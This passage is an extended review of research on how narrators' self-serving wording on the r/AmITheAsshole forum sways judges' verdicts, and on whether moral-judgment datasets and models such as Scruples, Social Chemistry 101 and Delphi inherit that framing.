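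Sorting can't be the whole explanation, though. If the label had no effect, the remaining participants would have shown the opposite pattern and the overall averages would have been equal, but neither happened. The effects also remained in nearly every case after the researchers controlled for attitudes and demographics. The overall differences, which are about 40% to 70% as large as the effects among citers, are the safer guide to how much the label affects people.

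In most of the reports, the label also came with extra information. The person who called the accused student a victim was often "a close friend of both students", and in the police case an eyewitness took one side or the other. A reader could reasonably treat a mutual friend's opinion as evidence, just as judges in the worked example's mitigation world could reasonably count the hospital visit.

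The label may have a larger effect when readers have little other information. The effect was largest in the domestic violence case, and Flusberg and colleagues suggest this was because the report was brief. If so, labels should matter less in forum posts, which are usually far longer. But their second experiment directly compared a sparse report with a detailed one and found no difference, so this explanation remains a guess.

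### When the people are already famous

An earlier series of experiments by Flusberg, van der Vord, Husney and Holmes, published in 2022, included a real case. In 2018, while the US Senate was considering Brett Kavanaugh for the Supreme Court, Christine Blasey Ford accused him of sexual assault, which he denied. Participants read a report that called Ford the victim of assault, called Kavanaugh the victim of false allegations, or used no victim label. According to Flusberg and colleagues' summary of the series, participants tended to give more support to whoever was called the victim, but again reliably only if they cited the label.

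Among participants who did not cite the label, calling Kavanaugh a victim seemed to backfire. They supported him less than participants whose report used no label. They were also more liberal, and accepted fewer common myths about rape, than most of the other participants. They may have noticed the attempt to win their sympathy and resented it. Alternatively, Kavanaugh's supporters may have been more likely to cite a label that favoured him. His opponents would then be overrepresented among those who did not cite it, and that group's average support would be low whatever the report called him. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

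Forum judges rarely know the people in a story, so they have no fixed opinion of the narrator to defend. They may have firm opinions about mothers-in-law or people who bring small children to weddings, however, and a plea for sympathy could irritate them in the same way. (Self-justification can backfire with language models too, as experiments with rewritten stories have found.)

### Readers who expect a one-sided account

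Participants in these experiments had little reason to distrust the wording. A news report appears to come from someone outside the dispute, and a vignette has no visible author. But forum judges know that the narrator is a party to the dispute and can allow for that.

The first of the 2026 experiments offers the most direct evidence on whether readers discount self-serving statements. About 400 of the 600 participants read a report with a victim label, and for roughly half of these the label came from the person the report described. The accused student, for example, said, "I am a victim of false allegations and I deserve to be believed." In the other labelled reports, it came from a friend. If readers do discount self-serving statements, the label should have worked less well when people applied it to themselves.

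Support for the accused was 0.85 points higher when he claimed the label for himself than when the accuser claimed it for herself. When friends supplied the labels, the gap was 0.31 points. The difference between these gaps was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that claiming the label oneself is more persuasive than having a friend supply it, but it gives no sign that it is less persuasive either. Participants also didn't think the accused was more manipulative or self-important when he claimed the label himself. This result partly answers the objection about the mutual friend, because the label still affected support when no third party vouched for anyone.

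Flusberg and colleagues connect the finding to truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest unless they have a specific reason for suspicion. Forum judges arguably have such a reason in every story they read. Flusberg and colleagues also report earlier research in which teaching people about DARVO weakened its effect. DARVO is psychologists' name for a tactic in which an accused person denies the act, attacks the accuser and reverses the roles of victim and offender. Regular judges on the forum may have learned a similar lesson from reading hundreds of defensive narrators.

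The experiments differ from the forum in several other ways. Participants judged alleged sexual assaults and a shooting, while the forum excludes violent conflicts. The facts were in dispute in most of the reports, so participants had to decide whom to believe, whereas forum judges mostly accept the stated events and decide who behaved badly. The 2026 experiments also tested only the word "victim". Flusberg and colleagues note that the effect of selective emphasis and tone remains untested, yet a forum narrator who overslept is more likely to write that the alarm failed than to claim to be a victim.

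The experiments also recorded ratings, whereas a forum judge posts a verdict code. A shift of 3 percentage points in blame changes the code only if the judge was already close to choosing a different one. The same wording might therefore matter a great deal when blame is evenly balanced and hardly at all when one side is clearly more at fault.

Even judges who expect spin might not remove its influence from the verdicts. In the worked example, trusting judges blame the narrator for the serious act 80% of the time after a plain account and 50% after a self-serving one. Suppose the judges know that half of the accounts are self-serving but can't tell which ones. They could correct for this by becoming 15 points harsher towards everyone, which would raise the blame rates to 95% and 65%. The average would be right, at 80%, but the 30-point gap would remain, and narrators who gave plain accounts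 would be blamed too often because of other narrators' spin. A value learner trained on these verdicts would still learn to blame narrators less when their wording is self-serving.

To close the gap, judges have to recognize which accounts are self-serving and by how much. They may manage this with a phrase such as "my alarm didn't wake me", which they can see and question. Omissions are harder, because a judge who reads the shortened airport story may suspect that the narrator left something out but can't tell whether it was drinking the night before or working a night shift.

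## The Scruples corpus and the models trained on it

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) turned posts from r/AmITheAsshole into a public dataset for training models to learn human values. One part, the Anecdotes, pairs whole stories with the forum's verdicts. The other, the Dilemmas, pairs judgments from paid crowd workers with short descriptions of what narrators did. Parts of this material were later used to train Delphi, a model that became well known for answering moral questions from the public.

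### From post to anecdote

One narrator in the Anecdotes opened the door to a salesperson, said "Sorry, not interested" before the salesperson could speak, and closed it. A friend thought this was rude, but the narrator felt it had saved the salesperson's time as well as their own. The narrator posted the story under the title "Closing the door in a salespersons face?"

Lourie and colleagues built the dataset from posts dated November 2018 to April 2019 in an archive of Reddit. They wrote rules to discard unusable posts, such as deleted ones, moderators' notices and very short texts. Of the 625 posts they checked by hand, 56% were unusable.

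Narrators can edit their posts after reading the comments, and an edit such as "OK, I was wrong" reveals the verdict. Scruples therefore uses the original text, which a forum bot copies into the comments, and excludes any post without such a copy. But if a narrator's edit added a relevant fact, later judges may have reacted to something that the stored story lacks.

To label the stories, a program searched the top-level comments for the verdict codes and phrases such as "everyone sucks here". If a comment contained two codes, the program took the first, unless a word such as "but" between them signalled a change of mind. Each story then received a tally of votes instead of a single official verdict. The salesperson story received seven votes for NTA and none for any other verdict.

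The Scruples corpus contains 32,766 anecdotes with 626,714 judgments. The average is 19 judgments per story, but the median is eight because a few stories attracted thousands. If half of all potential judges would blame a narrator, the share who do so in a sample of eight has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Even a large effect of wording would therefore be hard to see in a typical story, though it could still affect what a model learns from thousands of stories.

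### Two readings of the label frequencies

In the 2,500 stories set aside for development, readers blamed the other party nearly twice as often as the narrator (54.4% of individual judgments against 29.8%). They blamed no one in 8.9% of judgments, blamed everyone in 4.8% and asked for more information in 2.1%.

The gap between the share of judgments against narrators and the share against other parties must come from who posts or from how they describe the quarrel. If both parties to every quarrel posted the same facts, in wording that had no effect on judges, each judgment against the narrator in one post would match a judgment against the other party in the other post, and the two shares would be equal. People who behaved well may be more likely to ask the forum, perhaps because a relative has unfairly told them off. Or narrators may make themselves look good through spin or omission. The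 frequencies fit either explanation, or any mixture of the two.

Part of the gap may also come from the codes. Lourie and colleagues count every NTA as a judgment that the other party was wrong, so their data show seven people condemning a salesperson for knocking on a door. Some of those people may have meant only that the narrator had done nothing terrible.

Judges ask for a fact only if they notice it is missing, so the 2.1% share for INFO does not show that narrators rarely leave out anything important. The shortened airport story, for example, reads as complete without the night out. The program also missed about a fifth of the INFO comments in a hand-checked sample, although correcting for this would raise the share only to about 2.5%.

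### How a title carries framing to new judges

The narrator can still influence the Dilemmas, even though the people who judged them never read the stories, because the acts they judged were taken from the narrators' titles. Titles on the forum usually summarize what the narrator did, so Lourie and colleagues used rules to turn each title into a short phrase, such as "not offering to pick up my friend". This worked for 94.4% of the stories. They then paired these acts at random and asked five crowd workers which act in each pair was less ethical.

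The workers could not be swayed by a long self-defence or by other people's comments. However, the phrase they judged was still the narrator's own description. Suppose a woman tells her brother, who has been living in her flat, to leave by the end of the month. She could give her post either of these titles:

| | Softer title | Harsher title |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AITA for asking my brother to move out? | AITA for kicking my brother out? |
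| Act the workers see | asking my brother to move out | kicking my brother out |
| Acts with this main verb judged better | 1,202 | 72 |
| Acts with this main verb judged worse | 676 | 164 |
| Share judged better | 64% | 31% |

The titles are invented, but the counts come from the Dilemmas training data. A model that knew only the main verb would favour the woman under the softer title and condemn her under the harsher one. The workers couldn't correct for this by checking how much notice the brother had, because the story was not in front of them. (A strict reader might say that "asking" implies he could refuse. If he couldn't, the softer title shades into misreporting the facts.)

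People ask for all sorts of small things, while "kicking" usually refers to something drastic, so the verb and the act vary together here, as they do in the full stories. The counts therefore don't show that changing the verb would move the workers' judgments by 33 points. Some verbs are misleading in other ways. Workers judged acts described with "helping" worse nearly twice as often as better, probably because many of those titles are about not helping.

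Random pairing does not solve the problem either. It determines which acts are compared, but each narrator has already chosen the words that describe the act, so equally bad acts can still rank differently, as the diary and the bicycle did in the worked example.

Titles also determine which act the workers judge. The narrator of the airport story could ask about "refusing to pay for my sister's new ticket" or about "making my sister miss her flight". Both fairly describe part of the story, but the first leaves out the broken promise.

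The distortion can also work against the narrator. The salesperson title sounds worse than the story, which includes an apology. Lourie and colleagues note that some users "editorialize or choose humorous titles", and a narrator who wants readers has a reason to make the act sound shocking. Title framing therefore adds error in both directions, and it is unknown how far the errors cancel out.

Models also seem to exploit wording more easily in these short phrases than in full stories. The researchers scored models by F1, which rises towards 1 as a model finds more of the right labels and makes fewer false guesses. On the Dilemmas, a simple model that used only the words and short phrases in the text scored 0.643, compared with 0.505 for random guessing. On the Anecdotes, the same kind of model did no better than guessing. Lourie and colleagues suggest that vocabulary matters more in the Dilemmas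 because each describes a single act with little narrative around it.

### What Social Chemistry 101 and Delphi took from the forum

*SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) used the forum's titles without its votes. Its 104,000 one-sentence situations include 30,000 titles from the forum, and the rest came from a confessions forum, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Crowd workers read each situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb based on it, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". They wrote 292,000 rules in total.

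The workers made their own judgments, so a narrator gained nothing from having won over the forum. But the title still influenced which rules they wrote. In one of the paper's examples, "Punching someone" leads to a rule against injuring people, while "Punching a friend who stole from me" also leads to rules about theft, betrayal and the wish for revenge. The longer title adds a relevant fact, and workers should respond to it. The brother's case is more troubling because both titles describe the same eviction. The softer title might prompt "It's okay to ask a relative to move out", and the harsher one "It's wrong to throw family out". Both rules are sensible, but a model that learns them may judge the eviction differently depending on the verb.

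The instructions probably weakened this effect. Workers had to write rules that made sense on their own and applied to more than one situation, so they would have dropped much of the narrator's phrasing.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) then introduced the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.67 million moral judgments combined from several such datasets, and Delphi, a model trained on it. Delphi takes a short description of an act and returns a judgment such as "it's rude". About 87% of the Norm Bank comes from Social Chemistry 101. If titles from r/AmITheAsshole produced their proportional share of that dataset's rules, roughly a quarter of the Norm Bank started from those titles.

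The direct contribution of Scruples was much smaller, at 28,296 comparisons between pairs of acts, or 1.7% of the total. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, a 2022 study of Delphi's moral principles, lists Scruples among the model's sources and describes it as a collection of 32,000 real-life anecdotes. The Norm Bank contains neither the forum's stories nor its verdicts, though a reader of that description could easily conclude that Delphi learned from them. Jiang and colleagues also left out the long Reddit stories in another of their sources, the ETHICS benchmark.

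| Dataset | Text taken from the forum | Who judged it | Forum votes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples Anecdotes | Title and full story | Forum judges | Yes |
| Scruples Dilemmas | Act extracted from the title | Crowd workers comparing two acts | No |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Title | Crowd workers writing rules | No |
| Norm Bank | Titles and rules from Social Chemistry 101, pairs of acts from Scruples | The same crowd workers | No |

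Some post titles also appeared in Delphi's training data as context. Jiang and colleagues presented an act once by itself and once with the situation that had inspired the rule, and gave both versions the same label. This may have taught the model to give the same judgment whether or not a narrator's words accompanied the act, which would reduce the effect of spin. However, the worker who supplied the label had already read those words and may have been influenced by them.

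### Delphi's sensitivity to wording

Delphi matched the crowd workers' judgments on 92.8% of the Norm Bank examples held out from training. Those examples came from the same sources as the training data, so a model that had learned the framing of titles would not score lower because of it.

The journal version of the work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, offers more relevant evidence. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) wrote 259 situations that add context to a simple act. Delphi's judgments always moved in the same direction as those of human participants, and agreement was 74.5% when the size of the shift also counted. Delphi's judgment of driving a friend to the airport is positive, but it becomes "You shouldn't" if the driver was drunk the night before. This shows some sensitivity to moral content, but a test for spin would keep the facts fixed and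 change only how someone describes them.

In another experiment, the researchers gave Delphi 8,094 statements about human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted each disagreement as an error. The error rate was 1.3%, and it fell to 0.2% when they changed "have" to "should have". They conclude that the model has learned people's aspirations against social bias. The small change of wording clearly affected the model's answers, but it also changed the claim, since someone can believe that poor people should have a right and deny that they have it in practice.

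The researchers varied grammar and punctuation during training so that Delphi would treat "eating pizza" and "ate pizza" alike. None of these variations shifts responsibility the way "my alarm didn't wake me" does.

They also built a hybrid system that collects Delphi's judgments on several paraphrases of the same event, checks them for contradictions and combines them with explicit moral rules. In their example, Delphi rates "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral but close paraphrases as negative, and the hybrid system's final judgment is negative. The example shows that wording alone can change Delphi's answer, but the paper's main text gives no overall rate for how often this happens.

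Paraphrasing could in principle reduce the influence of a narrator's wording, but this system keeps a paraphrase only if it implies the original, follows from it and preserves who did what. It is therefore unlikely to turn a sentence in which the alarm is at fault into one in which the narrator is.

Critics have focused on other weaknesses. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) questions whether the Norm Bank is a representative sample of situations that call for moral judgment. It also objects that the data mix moral judgments with other advice, such as not drinking soy milk if you are allergic to it. The sampling concern also applies to the forum's titles, which come only from people who had a reason to ask strangers for a verdict.

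Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi found it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. Delphi's judgment barely changed until the last amount, even though the facts changed enormously and the wording hardly did. A model can evidently be both too sensitive to phrasing and not sensitive enough to facts.

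### Disagreement among judges and a bias they share

Lourie and colleagues did address one kind of uncertainty in the forum's verdicts. An ordinary classifier may give YTA a probability of 50% either because the judges are likely to split evenly or because they are likely to agree but the classifier can't predict on which side. The researchers wanted a model that could distinguish moral disagreement from uncertainty in its own predictions.

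Their model outputs a positive number, α, for each verdict. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible split of the votes. The expected share for a verdict is its α divided by the sum of all the α values, and a larger sum means the model is more certain of the split. With only two verdicts, values of 1 and 1 give an expected share of 50% but treat every split as equally likely. Values of 50 and 50 also give 50% but put about 95% of the probability on splits between 40% and 60%.

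This method helps with stories that divide people for good reason, but it can't detect a bias that affects all the judges of a story. It assumes that each story i has its own probability p<sub>i</sub> of receiving each verdict from a randomly chosen judge, and that the observed votes are independent draws from p<sub>i</sub>. Every judge of a story reads the same text, so any effect of the wording is already part of p<sub>i</sub>. Extra votes only make the estimate of p<sub>i</sub> more precise.

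In the worked example's spin world, self-serving wording lowers blame for the serious act from 80% to 50%. A model trained on enough self-serving stories would predict an even split with high confidence and classify the act as controversial, even though judges who read plain accounts largely agree about it. If the wording persuaded every judge, the model would confidently predict a consensus in the narrator's favour.

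Lourie and colleagues' performance target has the same limitation. They estimate the best score any model could achieve by considering one that predicts p<sub>i</sub> exactly for every story. Such a model would reproduce the full effect of wording on the judges. A model that corrected for spin would fall short of the target, just as the fair-wording learner had the largest prediction error in the worked example.

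The method might still help a researcher find stories to examine, because votes will split if some judges notice a narrator's slant and others don't. But votes also split when judges hold different values or when both parties behaved badly, and the model's output looks the same in each case. To find the cause, the researcher would need votes on a second version of the story.

The estimate of the best score also assumes that judges vote independently and that the number of votes is unrelated to the verdict. Both assumptions are doubtful on the forum. Lourie and colleagues excluded replies to other comments partly to make the votes more independent, and they note that the reply form appears above the existing comments, but judges can still scroll down and read them before writing. The number of votes may also depend on the story, since an outrageous one may attract more judges than a mild one.

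### Whether trained models pick up spin

Researchers could directly measure how much spin a model picks up by training it on forum verdicts and then testing it on reworded stories with the same facts. Lourie and colleagues trained such models but report no such test. Delphi can't provide this evidence because it did not learn from the forum's verdicts. The claim that training passes spin from these verdicts to a value learner is therefore inferred, not measured.

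The inference is reasonable, because wording changes at least some readers' judgments in controlled experiments and training rewards a model for using whatever predicts readers' votes. But the size of the effect depends on how well the model interprets the stories, and the Scruples models did this poorly. The best F1 on the Anecdotes test set was 0.305, compared with 0.490 for people and an estimated maximum of 0.707. The models may have missed the narrator's framing along with much of the moral content, or they may have relied on wording because the events were too hard to follow.

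Lourie and colleagues trained one baseline classifier on features of style alone, including sentence length, punctuation and how often each part of speech appeared. Its F1 was 0.162, almost the same as the 0.161 they got by ignoring the stories. These crude features seem to reveal little about the verdict. But a count of verbs does not show whether the narrator or the alarm is the subject of a sentence. Self-serving wording can also change verdicts without predicting them if the narrators who use it have behaved worse, because the two effects can offset each other.

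The corpus already has what a first test would need, including 2,500 test stories not used to train the models. Researchers could apply the rewriting test from the worked example to these stories, then compare both the model's predictions and new judges' verdicts across the two versions of each story.

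## Studies that link narrators' language to the verdicts they receive

Experiments show that wording can change people's judgments, but the experiments used short, mostly invented accounts. Several researchers have looked for similar patterns in the forum's own posts by counting features of narrators' language and comparing posts with different verdicts. They found many differences, most of them small, and some of their results contradict each other.

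### Passive sentences and semantic roles

In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021) analysed 22,795 posts from the same six months as the Scruples corpus. They kept only posts with a YTA or NTA verdict, of which 40.3% were YTA. They tested whether two laboratory findings about blame hold when people tell stories about themselves.

Zhou and colleagues predicted that YTA posts would contain more passives with the narrator as subject, because Bohner had found that passive sentences can make victims seem more responsible. The psychologists Gray and Wegner found that people blame agents, who act, more than patients, who are acted upon. This implies that narrators should appear more often as agents in YTA posts and more often as patients in NTA posts.

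The researchers found passives with a parser, a program that labels the grammar of each sentence. "I was removed from the bridal party" counts as a passive with the narrator as subject. They checked 500 posts by hand, and about 98% of the passives the parser had marked were correct. A second program labelled semantic roles, or who does what to whom regardless of the grammar. In "John was hit by me", John is the subject but the narrator is the agent. A narrator who merely wants something also counts as an agent.

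| Measure | YTA posts | NTA posts | Predicted to be higher in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of passives with the narrator as subject | 37.4% | 45.8% | YTA |
| Share of agents who are the narrator | 50.2% | 48.2% | YTA |
| Share of patients who are the narrator | 23.2% | 23.8% | NTA |

The prediction about agents and patients held, but passives had the opposite effect to the one predicted. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because the experimenters had tighter control over their stories and participants, or because the forum is a more natural setting. A simpler explanation may be that Bohner's sentences describe a victim from outside, while a narrator who writes "I was removed from the bridal party" is reporting what somebody else did to them. The subject of such a sentence is usually also its patient, so the passive result may be more evidence that narrators who are acted on get milder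 verdicts, and the passive voice itself may have no effect.

The differences are tiny in an actual post. A YTA post has about 32 agents on average, so the 2-point gap amounts to less than one extra mention of the narrator as agent in the whole story. Passives are rare, at 1.39 per post, and the 8-point gap there comes to roughly one extra first-person passive in every nine NTA posts. (The paper is also inconsistent about how common these are. One of its tables puts the narrator in the subject position of 42.4% of all passives, and its discussion section puts the figure at 30.5%.)

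All three differences are statistically significant in the researchers' test, and the one for agents is far beyond what chance would produce. But the test treats every mention as independent, even though a narrator who habitually writes "I" contributes many mentions. This makes the results look more certain than they are. The 0.6-point difference for patients might not be significant in a test that counted each post once.

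### How well the roles predict a verdict

Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict verdicts from these features using logistic regression, which relies on a weighted sum of the features, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns. For comparison, they trained the same models on 43,110 features that record the words and word pairs in each post. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the two verdicts.

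| Features | Number of features | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the post | 1 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Length and passives | 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Length and semantic roles | 8 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Words and word pairs | 43,110 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

With a random forest, eight features based on length and roles performed almost as well as the 43,110 word features. With logistic regression, they performed much worse than the word features. The random forest results were close in good part because that model made poor use of the word features. Logistic regression, a simpler model, performed better with the same word features.

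All of these predictions are weak. Tossing a coin would score about 0.50, and length alone accounts for most of the gain from there to 0.56, with the roles adding only 0.01. A model that always answers NTA scores just 0.37 because this kind of average heavily penalizes a model that never predicts one of the verdicts. Given one YTA post and one NTA post, either model with length and roles correctly picks the YTA post about 59% of the time, compared with 67% for the best word-based model.

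A value learner given only who does what in a story would therefore predict its verdict poorly. Framing could still have a substantial effect on judges because, as the worked example illustrated, a real effect of wording can vanish from the raw figures if the narrators who use that wording have behaved worse.

### Agency in the choice of verb

Giorgi and colleagues studied a larger set of 38,060 posts, all at least 500 words long, and measured many more features. They tried to separate the writer as a person in the story (the "author as character") from the writer as the voice telling it (the "author as narrator"). They described the character by age, gender, power over others and the mood of the sentences in which the character appears. They measured the narrator through pronouns, emotional vocabulary and other features of style.

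This division resembles the one between moral content and framing but doesn't match it. For instance, Giorgi and colleagues assign verbs to the character, although the narrator chooses between "I left" and "I had to leave". They acknowledge that some of the boundaries are unclear because the reader meets the author as both character and narrator in the same text.

The largest differences that Giorgi and colleagues report are below 0.3 standard deviations. Among single words, "edit" (0.24) and "think" (0.20) were the most typical of YTA posts, and "my" (0.27) and "mom" (0.19) of NTA posts. Among word categories, YTA posts had more words of insight, such as "know" and "feel" (0.22), and more tentative words, such as "if" and "some" (0.18). NTA posts had more family words (0.24), more of "I", "my" and "me" (0.17), and more concrete language. The researchers conclude that blamed narrators tell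 more opinionated stories with fewer concrete facts.

Much of this could have other causes. "Mom" and "dad" are typical of NTA posts and "girlfriend" and "wife" of YTA posts, but quarrels with parents and quarrels with partners differ in more than the words used to describe them. Giorgi and colleagues observe that people on Reddit tend to edit a post when commenters criticize it, so the word "edit" may be a result of the criticism. The same could be true of "thanks", "feedback", "realize" and "admit", which were also more common in YTA posts and could all appear in a note added after criticism. The Scruples corpus avoids this problem by using the original text.

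Giorgi and colleagues found that blamed narrators "frame themselves as lacking agency", perhaps to look like victims, but Zhou and colleagues found that blamed narrators were agents slightly more often.

The two groups measured different things, however. Giorgi and colleagues used a verb list from *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017). Crowd workers had labelled about 2,000 verbs by whether the person doing the action seems powerful, decisive and able to drive their own story. "Determine" suggests high agency, while "experience" and "wait" suggest low. In "I waited for her", the narrator is an agent by Zhou's measure but has low agency by Giorgi's.

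The two studies also use different baselines. Zhou and colleagues calculated the narrator's share of all the agents in a post, so other people's actions lower the figure. Giorgi and colleagues averaged over the clauses in which the narrator appears. A narrator who writes "I waited, I needed a rest, I doubted her" scores high on the first measure and low on the second. Blamed narrators could therefore make up a large share of the agents in their posts and still choose verbs that convey little agency, in which case both results would be correct.

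### The same verbs with the opposite result

In *The Blame Game*, Xi and Singh (2023) used the same list of verbs and found the reverse, which makes that explanation less convincing. They analysed 32,696 posts from July 2020 to July 2021 and reported their results as odds ratios. The odds of blame are the probability that the narrator is blamed divided by the probability that they are not. An odds ratio above 1 means that these odds rise as the feature increases.

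Their odds ratio was 1.93 for the narrator as agent and 0.53 for the narrator as patient, both in line with Zhou's findings. But it was 2.00 for high-agency verbs, which contradicts Giorgi's result. The studies also disagree on other features.

| Feature | Blame in Giorgi and colleagues | Blame in Xi and Singh |
|---|---|---|
| High-agency verbs for the narrator | Lower | Higher (odds ratio 2.00) |
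| Negative sentiment | Lower | Higher (3.18) |
| Fear words | Lower | Higher, when they describe the narrator (2.33) |
| Tentative or hedging words | Higher | Lower (0.66) |

Differences in method may explain some of this. Giorgi and colleagues tested most features one at a time, while Xi and Singh fitted many together, so each of their figures describes what a feature adds after adjusting for the others. Xi and Singh also kept only posts with at least 50 top-level comments in which the majority agreed with the official verdict. The list of verbs is also rough. Sap and colleagues report agreement among the crowd workers of 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the workers rarely gave a verb opposite labels. They labelled 78% of the verbs as high in agency, which leaves limited room for narrators to differ.

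How researchers select posts and which other features they include can easily reverse a small association between a narrator's agency and the verdict. If the direction of the association depends on these choices, it is hard to believe that judges respond to agency in a consistent way.

Xi and Singh's odds ratios also make the effects look larger than they are. Each odds ratio describes a one-unit increase, and the agent feature is a ratio. If one unit means going from never being the agent to always being it, a rise of 2 percentage points, like the one Zhou and colleagues found, would increase the odds of blame by only about 1%.

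Their prediction scores are higher than Zhou's. Logistic regression on all their features reached an F1 of 0.65 on the test posts, and a version that used BERT, a language model that encodes the text itself, reached 0.72. When they removed the features describing the people in the story, the score fell to 0.49, which they take as a sign of how much those features matter. The drop is suspiciously large, because the remaining features included words and word pairs, which scored 0.62 by themselves in Zhou's logistic regression. BERT's score is easier to interpret. It shows that a post contains far more information about its verdict than simple counts capture, but it doesn't show how much of that information is fact and how much is framing.

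### Which passages judges respond to

In *Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives*, Xi and Singh studied which sentences judges noticed, something that word counts across a whole post cannot show. The forum's judges sometimes copy a sentence from the post into their comment and reply to it, so Xi and Singh collected 24,672 posts with such quotations. Judges had quoted about a fifth of the sentences in these posts. Xi and Singh then matched the sentences to a database of everyday events and the character traits people infer from them. For example, someone who "forces people" comes across as controlling.

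Judges were more likely to quote sentences about events that imply bad character, such as making threats. Among sentences about broadly similar events, they also favoured those that contained angry words or swearing, or that described a person who acts and has power over others. They were less likely to quote sentences that gave concrete background, such as when something happened. Judges often quoted sentences about someone being bullied, but these sentences went with less blame for that person.

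In the airport story, this pattern would give more weight to the sister's demand and the narrator's refusal than to the detail that the narrator came home at two. A narrator might then hide an awkward fact by stating it flatly among other details of time and place. Counting pronouns or agents could not detect this form of framing.

The evidence for this is indirect. A quotation shows what a judge chose to discuss, perhaps after reaching a verdict, and a fact that nobody quotes may still have influenced everyone. The groups of similar events are also very broad. One contains both "PersonX starts screaming" and "PersonX forgets to study", so a difference in language within it may reflect a difference in what people did.

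### Explanations other than the effect of wording

That last difficulty applies to all of these studies, because the act itself can determine whether the narrator is the agent or the recipient in the story. If a bride drops a bridesmaid from the wedding, the bride will almost inevitably be the agent in her own account and the bridesmaid the recipient in hers. If judges disapprove of dropping bridesmaids, agents will receive more blame in the data even if no judge pays any attention to grammar. The dilemma types that Yudkin and colleagues distinguish suggest how common this might be. In a story of intentional harm, the narrator is an agent almost by definition, whereas in a story of allowed harm, the narrator failed to prevent something and most of the agents are other people or events.

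Zhou and colleagues propose grouping posts by topic in future work. This would help with words such as "mom" and "girlfriend", but the bride's post and the bridesmaid's post would both be grouped under weddings.

A narrator's guilt may also affect their language. Zhou and colleagues suggest that narrators may deliberately adjust their use of "I" and "me" to seem less guilty. Giorgi's result on agency could arise this way if narrators who had behaved worse played down their own part and judges blamed them for the bad conduct that was still evident.

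Other guilty narrators confess, and judges who read "I know I let her down" may assign blame mainly because the narrator seems to accept it. Zhou and colleagues warn that judges may be responding to "the author's self-blame" and "are not picking up on the actual culpability in the described scenario". Xi and Singh similarly suggest that feelings of guilt in a post may influence the verdict. This wording affects judges in the opposite direction to spin, so the two effects could partly cancel in a large collection of posts. A confession can also contain moral content that gives judges a good reason to be harsher, such as an admission that the narrator knew how much the flight mattered.

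Length, the strongest single predictor in Zhou's small feature sets, may reflect how much detail a post contains. NTA posts averaged 384 words and punctuation marks, against 333 for YTA posts. The additional text could describe a good excuse or a long series of earlier provocations, which are facts rather than framing. Zhou and colleagues tried to allow for length by running their significance tests on sentences instead of whole posts, but this does not make the stories equally detailed. Length was also a poor predictor in Xi and Singh's study, where a baseline that used only the lengths of a post's sentences scored 0.38, worse than random guessing.

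Correlations between language and verdicts can also come from who the judges are. Zhou and colleagues point out that voters may be influenced by who appears to have written a post or comment. In Hou and colleagues' data, women wrote about 81% of the comments. Judges who shared the narrator's gender but not the other party's were 5.4 percentage points more likely to side with the narrator, with no detectable effect when the narrator and the other party were of the same gender. Any phrase that women use more often than men could therefore correlate with NTA verdicts even if it didn't influence the judges. Giorgi's study and Xi and Singh's study both found more blame for male narrators, although *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender* concludes from a causal comparison that the gap does not come from bias in the judges.

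Zhou and colleagues go too far when they conclude that "people seem to be judged by the way they present themselves", given how many alternative explanations there are. Their figures support the weaker claim that narrators who receive different verdicts write slightly differently on average. Xi and Singh are more careful and state that their coefficients do not represent direct causal effects.

If the link between grammatical agents and blame comes entirely from conduct, a value learner that relies on it will do no harm on ordinary forum posts, where grammar is a fair clue to what happened. But it could judge a bride more mildly for the same act if she learned to write "she was removed from the bridal party," even though that wording would not have fooled human judges.

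Giorgi and colleagues suggest an experiment that could distinguish some of these explanations. Researchers would change the verbs in existing posts to shift power from one person to another, then ask new readers for a verdict. The edits would need care, since replacing "asked" with "forced" changes what happened as well as how it sounds. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* uses a safer edit, adding a sentence in the narrator's voice, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", without changing any events.

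## Matching similar stories: the study of gender and blame on Reddit

If two narrators tell nearly the same story but differ in one respect, that difference may well explain any difference in the verdicts they receive. Matching applies this idea to existing records by searching for pairs of cases that are alike except for the treatment. *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2025) makes the fullest use of matching on r/AmITheAsshole. Its treatment is the narrator's gender, which is much easier to separate from a story than framing is, so the study shows what matching can achieve under fairly favourable conditions.

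### Why judges blame men more often

Betti and colleagues collected 250,770 posts from 2014 to 2020. They kept 33,421 that had enough votes and in which the narrator gave an age and gender, usually in a tag such as "F26". For each post, they added up the scores of the comments giving each judgment and used the judgment with the highest total instead of the official verdict. YTA and ESH both counted as blame.

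Judges blamed the narrator in 7,269 of these posts (22%), and the odds of blame were 2.21 times as high for men as for women. Women wrote 21,612 of the posts, so judges blamed the narrator in about 31% of men's posts and 17% of women's. The gap appears across topics and age groups, and Botzer and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in earlier work.

One possible explanation is that judges are biased against men, perhaps because people tend to see men as agents and therefore as culprits. Another is that men post different stories. They may get into more dubious situations or be more willing to write about them, while women may turn to the forum for support when they are clearly in the right. Changing "M26" to "F26" in a post would change some verdicts if the first explanation is correct, but none if the second is.

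Laboratory results on gender and blame are mixed. Betti and colleagues cite experiments with invented stories in which people judged women who did wrong more mildly than men, but also a set of trolley dilemmas in which the protagonist's gender made no difference. Their ideal experiment would show judges the same post with a randomly assigned gender. Reddit does not allow this, so they looked for posts that came close to it.

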